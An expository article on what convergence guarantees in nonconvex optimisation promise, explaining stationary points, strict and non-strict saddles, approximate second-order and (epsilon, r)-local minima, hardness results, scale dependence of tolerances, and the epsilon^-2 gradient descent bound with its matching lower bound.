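# What convergence guarantees promise in nonconvex optimisation: stationary points, saddle points and local minima

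## What are stationary points, saddle points and local minima?

Training a machine-learning model usually means adjusting its numerical parameters to minimise a loss function f, which gives each setting of the parameters a number measuring how badly the model fits its data. An optimisation algorithm makes these adjustments step by step. If the loss is convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, every point where the slope is zero has the lowest possible loss. The losses of neural networks are not convex. On a nonconvex function, a point of zero slope may be the bottom of a valley, the top of a hill, or a pass between two valleys. Convergence guarantees are theorems about which kind of point an algorithm reaches and how many steps it needs. Most of the theorems that papers on neural network training cite concern only the size of the slope.

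### Gradient, Hessian and gradient descent

The list of all d parameters is a point x in d-dimensional space, and f assigns a number to each such point. The loss is typically an average, which Sidford (2019) writes in *Introduction to “Introduction to Optimization Theory”* as the mean of many terms, one for each data point.

The gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of the d partial derivatives of f. It points in the direction of steepest increase, and its length, the gradient norm ‖∇f(x)‖, is the slope in that direction. Gradient descent repeatedly updates x to x − eta·∇f(x), where eta is the step size. Where the gradient is zero, the update leaves x unchanged.

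The Hessian is the d-by-d matrix H of second partial derivatives, and it describes curvature. Along a direction v of length one, the curvature is the number vᵀHv, which is positive if f bends upward along v and negative if f bends downward. The eigenvectors of H are d perpendicular directions, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. The smallest eigenvalue matters most here, because no direction has a lower curvature. For a small move s, gradient and Hessian together give the approximation

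f(x + s) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·s + ½ sᵀHs.

At a point where the gradient is zero, the middle term is also zero. If the curvature term is nonzero, it determines whether nearby points are higher or lower.

### The kinds of stationary point

- A global minimum is a point where f is at least as low as anywhere else.
- A local minimum is a point where f is at least as low as everywhere within some small distance. A local maximum is the same with "high" for "low".
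- A stationary point is a point where the gradient is zero. Every local minimum and every local maximum of a differentiable function is one.
- A saddle point is a stationary point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum.
- A strict saddle is a stationary point whose Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, so that some direction bends downward.
- A non-strict saddle is a saddle point whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalue.

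A function of two variables, which Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, take from a textbook by Yurii Nesterov, has most of what is needed to see these at work:

f(x, y) = x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2.

The function f(x, y) = x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2 has gradient (x, y³ − y), which is zero only at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Its Hessian is diagonal, so its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, 1 and 3y² − 1. At (0, 1) and (0, −1) the eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so f curves upward in every direction and both points are local minima. They are also global minima, because f equals −1/4 at both and is never lower. At the origin, where f is 0, the eigenvalues are 1 and −1. Moving away from the origin, f rises along the x-axis and initially falls along the y-axis, so the origin is a strict saddle.

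Gradient descent on this function can converge to the saddle. Each step multiplies x by 1 − eta and turns y into (1 + eta)y − eta·y³, so y stays at zero if it starts there. Starting from (1, 0) with eta = 0.1, gradient descent reaches about (0.005, 0) after 50 steps. The gradient norm there is about 0.005 and still shrinking, but the loss is about 0.25 above its minimum. Starting points with y = 0 are unlikely because they form a single line in the plane, but they show that a small gradient does not guarantee that a point is near a minimum.

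Second derivatives do not always show whether a stationary point is a local minimum either. *Nonconvex Landscape & Finding Stationary Points* (Lee, 2024) gives the simplest case, x³ at 0. The first derivative 3x² and the second derivative 6x are both zero there, but 0 is not a minimum because every negative x has a lower value. The first and second derivatives of x⁴ are also zero at 0, yet 0 is a minimum. *Why Do Local Methods Solve Nonconvex Problems?* (Ma, 2021) gives a two-variable example, x₁² + x₂³, whose Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0 at the origin. The function decreases along the direction with zero curvature, and only third derivatives reveal this.

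| Function and stationary point | Smallest Hessian eigenvalue | Kind of point |
|---|---|---|
| x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2 at (0, ±1) | 1 | global minimum |
| x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2 at (0, 0) | −1 | strict saddle |
| −x² − y² at (0, 0) | −2 | maximum, also a "strict saddle" by convention |
| x³ at 0 | 0 | non-strict saddle |
| x⁴ at 0 | 0 | global minimum |
| −x⁴ at 0 | 0 | maximum |

A point where the gradient is zero is a local minimum if all eigenvalues of the Hessian are positive, and is not one if any eigenvalue is negative. If the smallest eigenvalue is zero, the point may be a local minimum, a local maximum or a non-strict saddle.

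The literature sometimes counts local maxima as saddle points. The definition of a strict saddle requires only a negative eigenvalue, so it includes maxima such as the origin of −x² − y². Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, go further and call every stationary point that is not a local minimum a saddle point, admitting that they "abuse nomenclature". The distinction makes little difference for minimisation, since maxima are just as unwelcome as saddles.

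### What the theorems assume about the loss

A gradient describes f at one point. Without some limit on how abruptly f can change, it would imply nothing about the point one step away, so nearly every theorem starts from a smoothness assumption. A function is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved:

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

If a twice-differentiable function has an L-Lipschitz gradient, its Hessian eigenvalues lie between −L and L, as *Saving Gradient and Negative Curvature Computations* (2017) notes. This limits the curvature, so a gradient step of length proportional to 1/L cannot badly overshoot.

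Guarantees about saddle points usually need a further assumption. A function is Hessian-Lipschitz with constant rho if its Hessian changes by at most rho times the distance moved. The size of a change in the Hessian is the greatest length it can produce when applied to a vector of length one. Under this assumption, the quadratic approximation above is off by at most rho‖s‖³/6. Nesterov and Polyak (2006) derive this bound in *Cubic regularization of Newton method and its global performance*. The two assumptions are still standard in recent work. Hermant, Aujol and colleagues (2026) adopt both in *Continuized Nesterov Momentum Achieves the O(ε^{-7/4}) Complexity in Smooth Nonconvex Optimization*, and note that a stationary point of such a function may still be a saddle or a maximiser.

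The running example meets these assumptions only on part of the plane. The entry 3y² − 1 grows without limit as y grows, so no finite L works everywhere. On the strip where y lies between −1 and 1, L = 2 and rho = 6 suffice, and gradient descent that starts in the strip with a step size of at most 1/2 never leaves it.

Almost every bound also depends on the initial gap, Delta, which is the loss at the starting point minus the lowest value the loss can approach. A run can therefore lower the loss by at most Delta. In the example, a run from (1, 0) has Delta = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

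### Counting steps

Theorists compare algorithms by counting their queries to an oracle, which returns a fixed type of information about f. An exact gradient oracle returns ∇f(x) for any queried x. A stochastic gradient oracle returns a random vector whose average is ∇f(x), and the variance of its noise, sigma², measures how far the returned vector typically is from ∇f(x). In Sidford's average over data points, such noise arises from computing the gradient of the term for one randomly chosen data point, which is correct on average and takes far less computation than going through the whole data set.

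The iteration complexity of a problem is the number of steps or oracle queries that suffices for every function in a stated class, such as all L-smooth functions with initial gap at most Delta. It doesn't count the arithmetic between queries, so a method with fewer steps may still take longer if each step uses a full Hessian. But the oracle model lets us prove that no method can succeed with fewer than a certain number of queries. Sidford points out that such proofs are often feasible, whereas proving that an explicitly given function is slow to optimise is mostly beyond current complexity theory.

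To prove an upper bound, one shows that a particular algorithm succeeds on every function in the class within a certain number of queries. A lower bound shows that no algorithm using the given oracle can succeed on the whole class with fewer than some number of queries. Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, describes the usual device for proving lower bounds, the "resisting oracle". It gives the least helpful answer that is still consistent with some function in the class, and the proof constructs the bad function only after the algorithm has stopped. When the upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor, the number of queries needed for that class is known up to that factor. Both bounds concern the hardest function in the class, so a method may well need fewer queries on a particular loss.

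A bound is dimension-free if it does not grow with d, the number of parameters. For a network with billions of parameters, a bound that grows with d can be too large to be useful.

### Why the theory settles for local goals

Finding a point whose loss is within epsilon of the global minimum takes an impractical number of queries for general nonconvex functions. Fawzi (2019), in *Topics in Convex Optimisation*, proves this with a resisting oracle. The proof considers functions on the d-dimensional unit cube whose value changes by at most M times the largest change in any coordinate, and an algorithm that can query function values. The cube is divided into boxes of side 3·epsilon/M, and the oracle answers every query with zero. If the algorithm finishes while some box contains neither a query nor its final answer, then a function that is zero outside that box and dips to −3·epsilon/2 at its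 centre is consistent with every reply. On that function, the loss at the algorithm's answer is 3·epsilon/2 above the minimum, which is more than the allowed epsilon. The algorithm must therefore visit almost every box, which takes about (M/(3·epsilon))^d queries. With ten boxes to a side and 20 parameters, that is about 10²⁰ queries.

Smoothness weakens this bound but does not remove it. Carmon, Duchi and colleagues (2017), in *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I*, cite a classical result of Nemirovski and Yudin that even if the first p derivatives are all Lipschitz and the oracle reveals every derivative at each query, the worst-case number of queries scales at least as (1/epsilon)^(d/p), where d is the number of parameters. Because d remains in the exponent, no dimension-free guarantee of near-global optimality can exist for this class of functions.

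Finding a point with a small gradient does not require searching the space. Wherever the gradient of an L-smooth function is larger than epsilon, a suitable step lowers the loss by at least a fixed amount. The loss can fall by at most Delta in total, so the number of such steps is limited, whatever d is. Finding a true local minimum is a stronger goal than finding a small gradient and a weaker one than finding a global minimum, but it too can be computationally hard in the worst case.

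Aiming for a local minimum can be worthwhile because in some nonconvex problems every local minimum is global. Ma gives the example of approximating a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues by xxᵀ, the product of a single vector x and its transpose. Apart from x = 0, every stationary point is an eigenvector of the matrix. Only those for the largest eigenvalue are local minima, and they are all global, so an algorithm that avoids the saddle points solves the whole problem. This result depends on the structure of the particular loss and does not follow from smoothness alone.

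### The approximate definitions

Algorithms stop after finitely many steps and rarely land exactly on a stationary point, so the theorems use tolerances. An epsilon-stationary point, also called an approximate first-order stationary point, is a point with

‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ epsilon.

In the running example with epsilon = 0.01, the minimum (0, 1) qualifies, and so does (0.005, 0), right next to the saddle.

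The stronger definition adds a condition on curvature. A second-order stationary point, at tolerance epsilon, is a point where

‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ epsilon and the smallest Hessian eigenvalue is at least −sqrt(rho·epsilon).

The square root puts the two conditions on a common scale. Suppose the gradient is zero at some point and the curvature along one direction is −c. As we move in that direction, the curvature can rise by at most rho per unit of distance, so it stays negative for a distance of at least c/rho. Over that distance, the downward slope builds up to at least c²/(2·rho). For c = sqrt(rho·epsilon), this slope is epsilon/2, which is about the size that the gradient condition allows. Milder negative curvature guarantees even less slope, so it would make little sense to forbid it while accepting gradients of size epsilon.

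Nesterov and Polyak arrived at the pairing through their algorithm, which minimises the quadratic approximation plus a penalty on the cube of the step length. When the penalty is matched to rho, a step of length r ends at a point where the gradient norm is at most rho·r² and the smallest eigenvalue is at least −1.5·rho·r. Because the first bound scales with r² and the second with r, they converted both quantities into lengths and took the larger as a single measure of local optimality. If r = sqrt(epsilon/rho), the gradient norm is at most epsilon and the smallest eigenvalue is at least −1.5·sqrt(rho·epsilon), which is the modern definition except for the factor 1.5. Some authors keep two independent tolerances, one for the gradient and one for the curvature. Jin and colleagues prefer the linked version and scale it so that its gradient condition is the same as for an epsilon-stationary point,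 which makes the computation needed to reach each goal directly comparable.

With rho = 6 and epsilon = 0.01, the curvature tolerance in the running example is about 0.245. The point (0.005, 0) has an eigenvalue of −1, so it fails. Only points within about 0.01 of one of the two minima pass. This result depends on epsilon. At epsilon = 1/6, the tolerance allows curvature down to −1, and the saddle itself counts as a second-order stationary point.

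Non-strict saddles satisfy second-order stationarity at every tolerance. The function x³ has zero gradient and zero curvature at 0, and so does −x⁴ at its maximum. Second-order stationarity is, as *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) puts it, "only a necessary condition for being a local minimum". It becomes sufficient at epsilon = 0 if every stationary point that is not a local minimum is a strict saddle, which has to be proved separately for the loss. This all assumes that the parameters are unconstrained. Under constraints, according to *The Computational Complexity of Avoiding Strict Saddle Points in Constrained Optimization* (2026), second-order stationary points have more than one established definition, and the picture is "far more complex".

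## What does "locally optimal to within epsilon" promise?

Stationarity conditions describe derivatives at a single point. Someone who has trained a model would rather know how much lower the loss could go if the parameters moved a little. The definition of an (epsilon, r)-local minimum puts this directly. It is a point x from which no move of length at most r lowers f by more than epsilon:

f(x + s) ≥ f(x) − epsilon for every s with ‖s‖ ≤ r.

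In *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) use this definition for functions on a box or another region with flat sides, and count only moves that stay inside the region. They concede that "local minimum" is "a bit of a misnomer", because with a large enough radius the definition describes a point that is globally optimal to within epsilon. The definition has the advantage of making sense at a boundary. For example, the function f(x) = x on the interval from 0 to 1 has no stationary point, but 0 is an (epsilon, r)-local minimum for every epsilon and r.

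The epsilon in this definition is an amount of loss, whereas in "epsilon-stationary point" it is a slope, meaning loss per unit of distance. To interpret "locally optimal to within epsilon", a reader therefore needs to know whether epsilon is a loss or a slope and, if it is a loss, over what radius the guarantee holds.

### From small derivatives to small gains

Call a fall in f a gain, and let g be the gradient norm at x. Suppose f is L-smooth, and move away from x in a straight line. At the start, the slope along the line is at least −g. After a distance t, the gradient has changed by at most L·t, so the slope is at least −g − L·t. Adding up these slopes over a distance r shows that the gain within radius r is at most

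g·r + L·r²/2.

Now suppose that f is also Hessian-Lipschitz and that the smallest Hessian eigenvalue at x is at least −h, where h is zero or positive. After a distance t, the curvature along the line is at least −h − rho·t. Adding up once gives a slope of at least −g − h·t − rho·t²/2, and adding up again gives a gain of at most

g·r + h·r²/2 + rho·r³/6.

Knowing the Hessian at x lets the r² term use the curvature there instead of L, the worst curvature that f could have anywhere. The remaining uncertainty then shrinks like r³.

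If L = rho = 1, the gradient tolerance is 0.01 and r = 0.1, the bound on the gain for an epsilon-stationary point is 0.001 + 0.005 = 0.006. For a second-order stationary point at the same tolerance, h = sqrt(0.01) = 0.1, so the bound is 0.001 + 0.0005 + 0.00017, or about 0.0017.

The radius in this example is sqrt(epsilon/rho), with epsilon as the gradient tolerance. At that radius the three terms of the second bound are always 1, 1/2 and 1/6 times epsilon^1.5/sqrt(rho), so a second-order stationary point rules out gains above

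(5/3)·epsilon^1.5/sqrt(rho).

The gradient term dominates at much smaller radii and the r³ term at much larger ones. Algorithms use the same radius. *Finding Stationary Points by Comparisons* (2026) gives a method that compares function values and takes steps of radius sqrt(epsilon/rho). Until the method visits a second-order stationary point, each step lowers f by an amount of order epsilon^1.5, so second-order stationary points are roughly the points where a step can no longer lower f by that much.

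### From small gains back to small derivatives

The argument also runs in the other direction. Let x be an (epsilon, r)-local minimum of a function on the whole space. A step of length t straight against the gradient lowers f by at least g·t − L·t²/2. If t is at most r, this gain cannot exceed epsilon, so

g ≤ epsilon/t + L·t/2 for every t up to r.

The best choice of t is sqrt(2·epsilon/L), which gives g ≤ sqrt(2·L·epsilon). If r is less than sqrt(2·epsilon/L), the best choice is t = r.

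For the curvature, let −h be the smallest Hessian eigenvalue at x, and move along its eigenvector. One of the two opposite directions does not initially lead uphill. A step of length r in that direction lowers f by at least h·r²/2 − rho·r³/6, and therefore

h ≤ 2·epsilon/r² + rho·r/3.

The strength of these inequalities depends heavily on the size of the tolerance relative to the radius. If the tolerance is L·r²/2, the curvature bound becomes h ≤ L + rho·r/3, which excludes nothing because an L-smooth function never has curvature below −L. Every point with zero gradient passes, including saddle points and maxima. For example, the function −L‖x‖²/2 has its maximum at the origin, and a move of length r from there lowers the function by exactly L·r²/2.

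If the tolerance is instead c·rho·r³ for some constant c, the bound becomes h ≤ (2c + 1/3)·rho·r. This bound shrinks with r, so a strict saddle with any fixed amount of negative curvature fails the test once the radius is small enough. Non-strict saddles can still pass. For example, x³ at 0 has rho = 6, and the gain within radius r is r³, which equals rho·r³/6.

In the numerical example, the maximum of −x²/2 satisfies the first-order bound of 0.006 but not the second-order bound of 0.0017, because a move within radius 0.1 can lower the function by 0.005. The ratio between the bounds also grows as the tolerance tightens. With a gradient tolerance of one millionth and r = 0.001, the first-order bound is about 300 times the second-order one.

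A small possible gain does not quite imply second-order stationarity at the original tolerance. Starting from the bound of 0.0017 at r = 0.1, the converse inequalities give h ≤ 0.37 and g ≤ 0.058, compared with 0.1 and 0.01 at the second-order stationary point. The function x²/2 reaches this weaker gradient bound, since its gradient at x = 0.058 is 0.058 but its minimum is only 0.0017 lower. More generally, a point on the steep side of a narrow valley can have a sizeable gradient even when the function can decrease very little.

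Papers use "approximate local minimum" for several of these conditions. *On the Local Minima of the Empirical Risk* (2018) uses it for second-order stationary points. *Lecture Notes* (2019) uses "second-order local minimum" for a point with gradient norm at most epsilon and curvature at least −sqrt(epsilon), without rho. *Local minima in quantum systems* (2023) allows a point at distance t, within some neighbourhood, to be lower by at most epsilon·t. For a smooth function on the whole space, this is little more than the gradient condition. If g is below epsilon, then g·t + L·t²/2 is at most epsilon·t for all t up to 2(epsilon − g)/L. A maximum therefore counts as an approximate local minimum in this sense at every positive epsilon.

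### Which radii make the problem easy

Daskalakis and colleagues sort the possible radii into regimes. Besides L, they use a constant G such that f changes by at most G times the distance moved. The table applies their regimes to the earlier example, x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2, on the square where x and y lie between −1 and 1, with a loss tolerance of 0.01. On this square, L = 2 and G is about 1.07.

| Regime | Radius | Radius in the example | Points that pass |
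|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | r < epsilon/G | below about 0.0093 | every point |
| Local | r < sqrt(2·epsilon/L) | below 0.1 | every point with zero gradient, and possibly others |
| Global | r comparable to the width of the region | about 2.8 or more | only points within 0.01 of the lowest loss |

The saddle at the origin counts as locally optimal to within epsilon throughout the local regime, and even beyond it, up to a radius of about 0.142, because its curvature of −1 is milder than L = 2 allows. At larger radii, a move along the y-axis can lower the function value by more than 0.01.

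Daskalakis and colleagues note that in the local regime, where r < sqrt(2·epsilon/L), projected gradient descent finds an (epsilon, r)-local minimum in a number of steps of order B·L/epsilon, if f lies between −B and B. Projected gradient descent takes ordinary gradient steps, but moves to the nearest point of the region after each one. They contrast this result with two-player problems, where the corresponding task can take exponentially many queries. For minimisation, however, the condition on r is equivalent to requiring that the tolerance epsilon exceed L·r²/2. When a paper reports that gradient descent efficiently finds "approximate local minima" in this regime, the result guarantees only first-order stationarity and doesn't rule out saddle points.

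In the global regime the problem is NP-hard, even for a constant tolerance. An algorithm that solved it in time polynomial in the input size would also give polynomial-time algorithms for many other problems. Nobody has found such an algorithm for those problems, and most researchers believe that none exists.

For the radii in between, *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* (Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) uses the name "first-order stationary regime" for tolerances of order r² or larger, where the error of L·r²/2 from replacing f by a linear function is acceptable. The paper is mainly about games with many players, but it proves that smaller tolerances are hard to reach even with a single player, which is ordinary optimisation.

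The proof starts from cliques. A clique in a graph is a set of vertices in which every two share an edge. Let omega be the size of the largest clique in a graph with d vertices, and let A be the d-by-d matrix with a 1 wherever two vertices share an edge and 0 elsewhere. With the sign turned round for minimisation, the loss is

f_k(x) = (1 − 1/k)·(x₁ + … + x_d)² − xᵀAx,

where every coordinate of x lies between 0 and 1. A theorem of Motzkin and Straus states that, among vectors with non-negative entries adding up to 1, the largest value of xᵀAx is 1 − 1/omega. If k is greater than omega, f_k is therefore positive everywhere except at the origin, which is the global minimum. If k is less than omega, f_k is negative along some ray that leaves the origin and runs into the box.

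Because f_k is purely quadratic, its values near the origin scale with r². Cai and colleagues show that at a tolerance of r²/(8d²), every (epsilon, r)-local minimum lies within r/2 of the origin when k is greater than omega, and farther than r/2 from it when k is less than omega. If a fast algorithm could find such points, one could run it for k = 1, 2, …, d and note the smallest k for which its answer lies within r/2 of the origin. That k would be omega or omega + 1, and even far cruder estimates of omega are NP-hard to compute.

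So, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a tolerance of r²/(16d²) over a box in high dimension. The same is true of a tolerance of K·r^(2+c) for any c above zero, even if K grows polynomially with d, because this tolerance falls below r²/(16d²) when r is small enough. For the functions f_k, whose L is at most 2d, tolerances above d·r² are easy to reach and tolerances below r²/(16d²) are hard.

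### Why second-order methods escape this result

In unconstrained space, efficient methods can find second-order stationary points, which achieve a tolerance of order rho·r³, or r^(2+c) with c = 1. This is consistent with the hardness result for the box because that result depends on the box's boundary constraints.

At the origin, the Hessian of f(x, y) = xy has eigenvalues 1 and −1, and the function decreases along (1, −1) and (−1, 1). In the whole plane the origin is a strict saddle, and a single eigenvector calculation finds a descent direction. If x and y must lie between 0 and 1, both directions leave the region, and the origin is a global minimum. The negative eigenvalue no longer settles whether a permitted move lowers f. That depends on whether any vector with non-negative entries has negative curvature. For f_k at the origin, such a vector exists exactly when the graph has a clique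 larger than k, which a single eigenvector calculation cannot determine.

*The Computational Complexity of Avoiding Strict Saddle Points in Constrained Optimization* compares two definitions of a constrained second-order stationary point, which differ because of the walls. The stronger definition requires nearly non-negative curvature along every permitted move that does not initially lead uphill, and in high dimension checking it is intractable in the worst case. The weaker definition considers only directions that run along all the walls touching the point, and it is easy to check. At a corner of a box no such directions exist, so the weaker curvature condition holds automatically. An efficient method can therefore find a point that meets the weaker definition even though moves into the box might still yield gains of order r².

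The result of Cai and colleagues does not apply when a network's weights are unconstrained, as they usually are in training. In that case, the bound of (5/3)·epsilon^1.5/sqrt(rho) holds at any second-order stationary point, provided the loss satisfies the smoothness assumptions.

### A small gradient with no stationary point nearby

The function e^(−x) decreases forever and has no stationary point. At x = 5 its gradient norm is about 0.007 and its curvature is positive, so x = 5 is an approximate second-order stationary point at tolerance 0.01. Meeting both conditions therefore doesn't imply that a true stationary point exists, let alone a local minimum.

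Ahmadi and Hall (2026), in *On Approximate Computation of Critical Points*, distinguish two kinds of approximate critical point, where "critical" means the same as "stationary". Their epsilon-approximate critical point is an epsilon-stationary point. An epsilon-near critical point is within distance epsilon of a point where the gradient is exactly zero.

For an L-smooth function, a point near a local minimum has a small gradient, because the gradient norm is at most L times the distance to the minimum. The converse requires curvature that stays away from zero. If every Hessian eigenvalue around the minimum is at least m > 0, a point in that region with gradient norm g is within g/m of the minimum. If the function is flat at the minimum, the distance can be much larger than the gradient norm. For example, x⁴ has a gradient of 0.004 at x = 0.1, so the distance to the minimum is 25 times the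 gradient.

Ahmadi and Hall cite a theorem of Ekeland that every differentiable function with a lower bound has epsilon-approximate critical points for every positive epsilon. Such a function may not have an exact critical point, and they show that deciding whether it does is NP-hard even for functions of the form e^p, where p is a cubic polynomial. The gradient of e^p is e^p times the gradient of p, so e^p and p have the same critical points, and deciding whether a cubic has one was already known to be NP-hard.

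Finding a point near a true critical point can be harder than finding one with a small gradient, as Ahmadi and Hall show with functions of the form e^w·q(x). Here w is one extra variable, and q is a polynomial that is never negative and equals zero only at points that encode a clique of a given size. For any x, making w negative enough shrinks the whole gradient below any tolerance, so an approximate critical point is easy to find. But the derivative with respect to w is e^w·q(x), which is zero only if q(x) is zero. Every true critical point therefore encodes a clique, which can be read off from any point close enough to it. They prove that finding a near critical point is NP-hard, even if the permitted distance grows almost as fast as √n, where n is the number of variables, and some critical point has all its coordinates in {−1, 0, 1}. The origin is always within √n of such a critical point.

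A bound on the gradient norm does not bound the distance to a stationary point or imply that the parameters converge.

### What the number epsilon depends on

A gradient norm has units of loss per unit of parameter. Multiplying the loss by a constant multiplies every gradient by the same constant. Using the total loss over a million examples instead of the average makes the gradient a million times larger at the same parameters. Ahmadi and Hall therefore state their hardness results relative to the size of a polynomial's coefficients, because otherwise scaling up the polynomial could make any fixed tolerance arbitrarily strict.

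The rho in the curvature condition keeps the two parts of second-order stationarity consistent under such changes. Multiplying the loss by 100 also multiplies the gradients, Hessians and rho by 100. If the gradient tolerance rises from epsilon to 100·epsilon, sqrt(rho·epsilon) also grows by a factor of 100, so the same points qualify. Without rho, the condition requires curvature of at least −sqrt(epsilon). That tolerance grows only tenfold, so some points that passed now fail. Including rho also keeps the two parts consistent when all the parameters are stretched by a common factor.

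Neural networks allow a kind of rescaling that no single constant corrects. Many of them use the ReLU function, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number a multiplies its output by a. One can therefore multiply the weights of one layer by a, divide those of the next layer by a, and leave every prediction unchanged. (Any bias terms in the first of these layers must also be multiplied by a.)

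Take the smallest possible case, with one weight u, a ReLU and a second weight v. For a single example with input 1 and target 1, let the loss be

f(u, v) = ½·(v·ReLU(u) − 1)².

At u = v = 0.9 the prediction is 0.81, the loss is about 0.018 and the gradient norm is about 0.24. At u = 9 and v = 0.09 the prediction and the loss are the same, but the gradient norm is about 1.7. In general, multiplying one layer's weights by a factor a and dividing the other's by a divides the first layer's gradient by a and multiplies the second's by a. If the two layers have gradient norms of 1 and 0.0001, choosing a = 100 makes both 0.01. The overall norm drops from 1 to 0.014, and the network still computes the same function.

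Rescaling the parameters also changes the curvature. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are both global minima of this small loss, but the largest Hessian eigenvalue is 2 at the first and about 100 at the second. Distances between parameter settings change too, so the (epsilon, r) definition also depends on scale. Exact stationary points and strict saddles remain so after such a rescaling, so only the approximate definitions depend on scale.

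Finally, the norm combines all d coordinates. If a network has 10 billion parameters and each entry of the gradient has size 10⁻⁷, the gradient norm is 10⁻⁷ times the square root of 10¹⁰, or 0.01. A gradient with one entry of 0.01 and zeros elsewhere has the same norm. Similarly, a move of length 0.1, spread evenly over those 10 billion parameters, changes each of them by one millionth. If epsilon and r stay fixed while the network grows, the gradient condition becomes stricter for a typical parameter, and the guarantee covers smaller changes to each one.

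## How many exact gradients does an epsilon-stationary point cost?

Among the local goals, an epsilon-stationary point takes the fewest gradients to guarantee. On any L-smooth function, gradient descent reaches one within 2·L·Delta/epsilon² steps, whatever the number of parameters. Many convergence theorems in machine learning are variations on this bound, and its proof takes a few lines.

### The gradient descent bound

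Recall that a step of length t straight against a gradient of norm g lowers an L-smooth function by at least g·t − L·t²/2. The best choice, t = g/L, makes this g²/(2L). Gradient descent with step size 1/L moves exactly this far, so

f(x − ∇f(x)/L) ≤ f(x) − ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L).

Now run T steps from a starting point x₀ and add up the T inequalities. The intermediate losses cancel, and the loss can fall by at most Delta in total, which leaves

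‖∇f(x₀)‖² + ‖∇f(x₁)‖² + … + ‖∇f(x_(T−1))‖² ≤ 2·L·Delta.

If all T gradients had norm greater than epsilon, the left side would exceed T·epsilon². So once T reaches 2·L·Delta/epsilon², at least one gradient has norm at most epsilon.

With L = 10, Delta = 1 and epsilon = 0.01, every step from a point with a gradient longer than 0.01 lowers the loss by at least 0.01²/20 = 0.000005. The loss can fall by at most 1, so there can be at most 200,000 such steps. Halving epsilon quadruples the bound, and reducing epsilon to 0.001 raises the bound to 20 million. Multiplying the loss and epsilon by the same constant also multiplies L and Delta by that constant, so the bound stays the same.

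The argument needs a step size matched to L. For a general step size eta, the guaranteed fall is eta·(1 − L·eta/2)·g², which is positive only if eta is below 2/L. With eta = 0.1/L, the bound in the example rises to about 1.05 million steps. With eta above 2/L, the iterates diverge on f(x) = L·x²/2, because each step multiplies x by 1 − L·eta, which is below −1.

### The guarantee covers the best iterate

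The theorem guarantees that some iterate among the first 200,000 has a small gradient, but not that the last one does. The sum of squared gradient norms is bounded over the whole infinite run, so at most 200,000 iterates have a gradient norm above 0.01 and the norm tends to zero, but the theorem gives no step after which it stays below 0.01. To use the guarantee, one can either keep the iterate with the smallest gradient so far or return an iterate chosen at random, whose squared gradient norm is on average at most 2·L·Delta/T. With noisy gradients, one cannot see directly which iterate is best, so theorems usually use the random choice.

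The gradient norm can rise a lot after it first becomes small. For example, the function x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2 has a strict saddle at the origin and minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1). If gradient descent starts at (1, 0.001) with step size 1/L = 0.5, the gradient norm falls from 1 to 0.019 at step 6, when the iterate is near the saddle at about (0.016, 0.011). The norm then climbs to 0.38 at step 16 as the iterate moves away along the y-axis, and drops below 0.02 again at step 19, close to (0, 1). With epsilon = 0.02, a rule that stops at the first gradient norm below epsilon would end the run at step 6, near the saddle.

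The proof doesn't rule this out, because it uses only gradient norms and the bound L on curvature. If the starting point is itself a saddle or a maximum, it meets the theorem's guarantee after zero steps. Worst-case bounds can also be very pessimistic. In this example, with L = 2 and Delta = 0.75, the bound for reaching a gradient norm of 0.02 is 7,500 steps, but the run needed six.

### Why no method improves on epsilon^(−2) for smooth functions

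Although momentum and Newton's method often beat gradient descent in practice, no method has a better exponent on L-smooth functions without further assumptions. Carmon and colleagues prove this in *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I*. Their result covers randomised algorithms, and it holds even if every query returns the Hessian and all higher derivatives along with the gradient.

The proof uses a function whose coordinates come to light one at a time. The idea goes back to a chain-like quadratic that Nesterov called the "worst function in the world":

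½(x₁ − 1)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)² + ½(x₂ − x₃)² + …

At the origin, only the derivative with respect to x₁ is nonzero. An algorithm that changes a coordinate only after seeing a nonzero derivative there can therefore change only x₁ at first. Once x₁ has moved, the next gradient can have a nonzero x₂ component, which lets the algorithm change x₂. It can start changing at most one new coordinate per query.

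This quadratic is convex, and its gradient can be small before the algorithm has discovered every coordinate. If the first K coordinates fall in equal steps from 1 to 0, the gradient norm is only 1/K, however many coordinates remain. Carmon and colleagues replace the quadratic links with terms that decrease as x_i increases. Each term is multiplied by a factor that is exactly zero until x_(i−1) is more than 1/2 away from zero. While x_(i−1) and x_i both lie between −1/2 and 1/2, the function does not depend on x_i, so its derivatives of every order with respect to x_i are zero. The gradient norm exceeds 1 wherever any coordinate lies between −1 and 1. To bring the norm down to 1, an algorithm must therefore move all T coordinates, and it discovers only one per query.

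Rescaling the function turns this into a bound. In the rescaled function, each coordinate must move a distance of order sigma, and the gradient stays above epsilon until the last one has done so. Each coordinate then adds an amount of order epsilon·sigma to the initial gap. Since the gradient has to change by about epsilon over that distance, L-smoothness requires sigma to be at least of order epsilon/L. With sigma that small, each coordinate adds about epsilon²/L, so a gap of Delta allows about L·Delta/epsilon² coordinates. Gradient descent lowers the loss by an amount of the same order per step, so the upper and lower bounds match up to a constant. That constant is at most 1/12 in the lower bound and 2 in the upper bound, so the theorem establishes how the number of gradients grows but doesn't show that any function really takes 200,000 steps.

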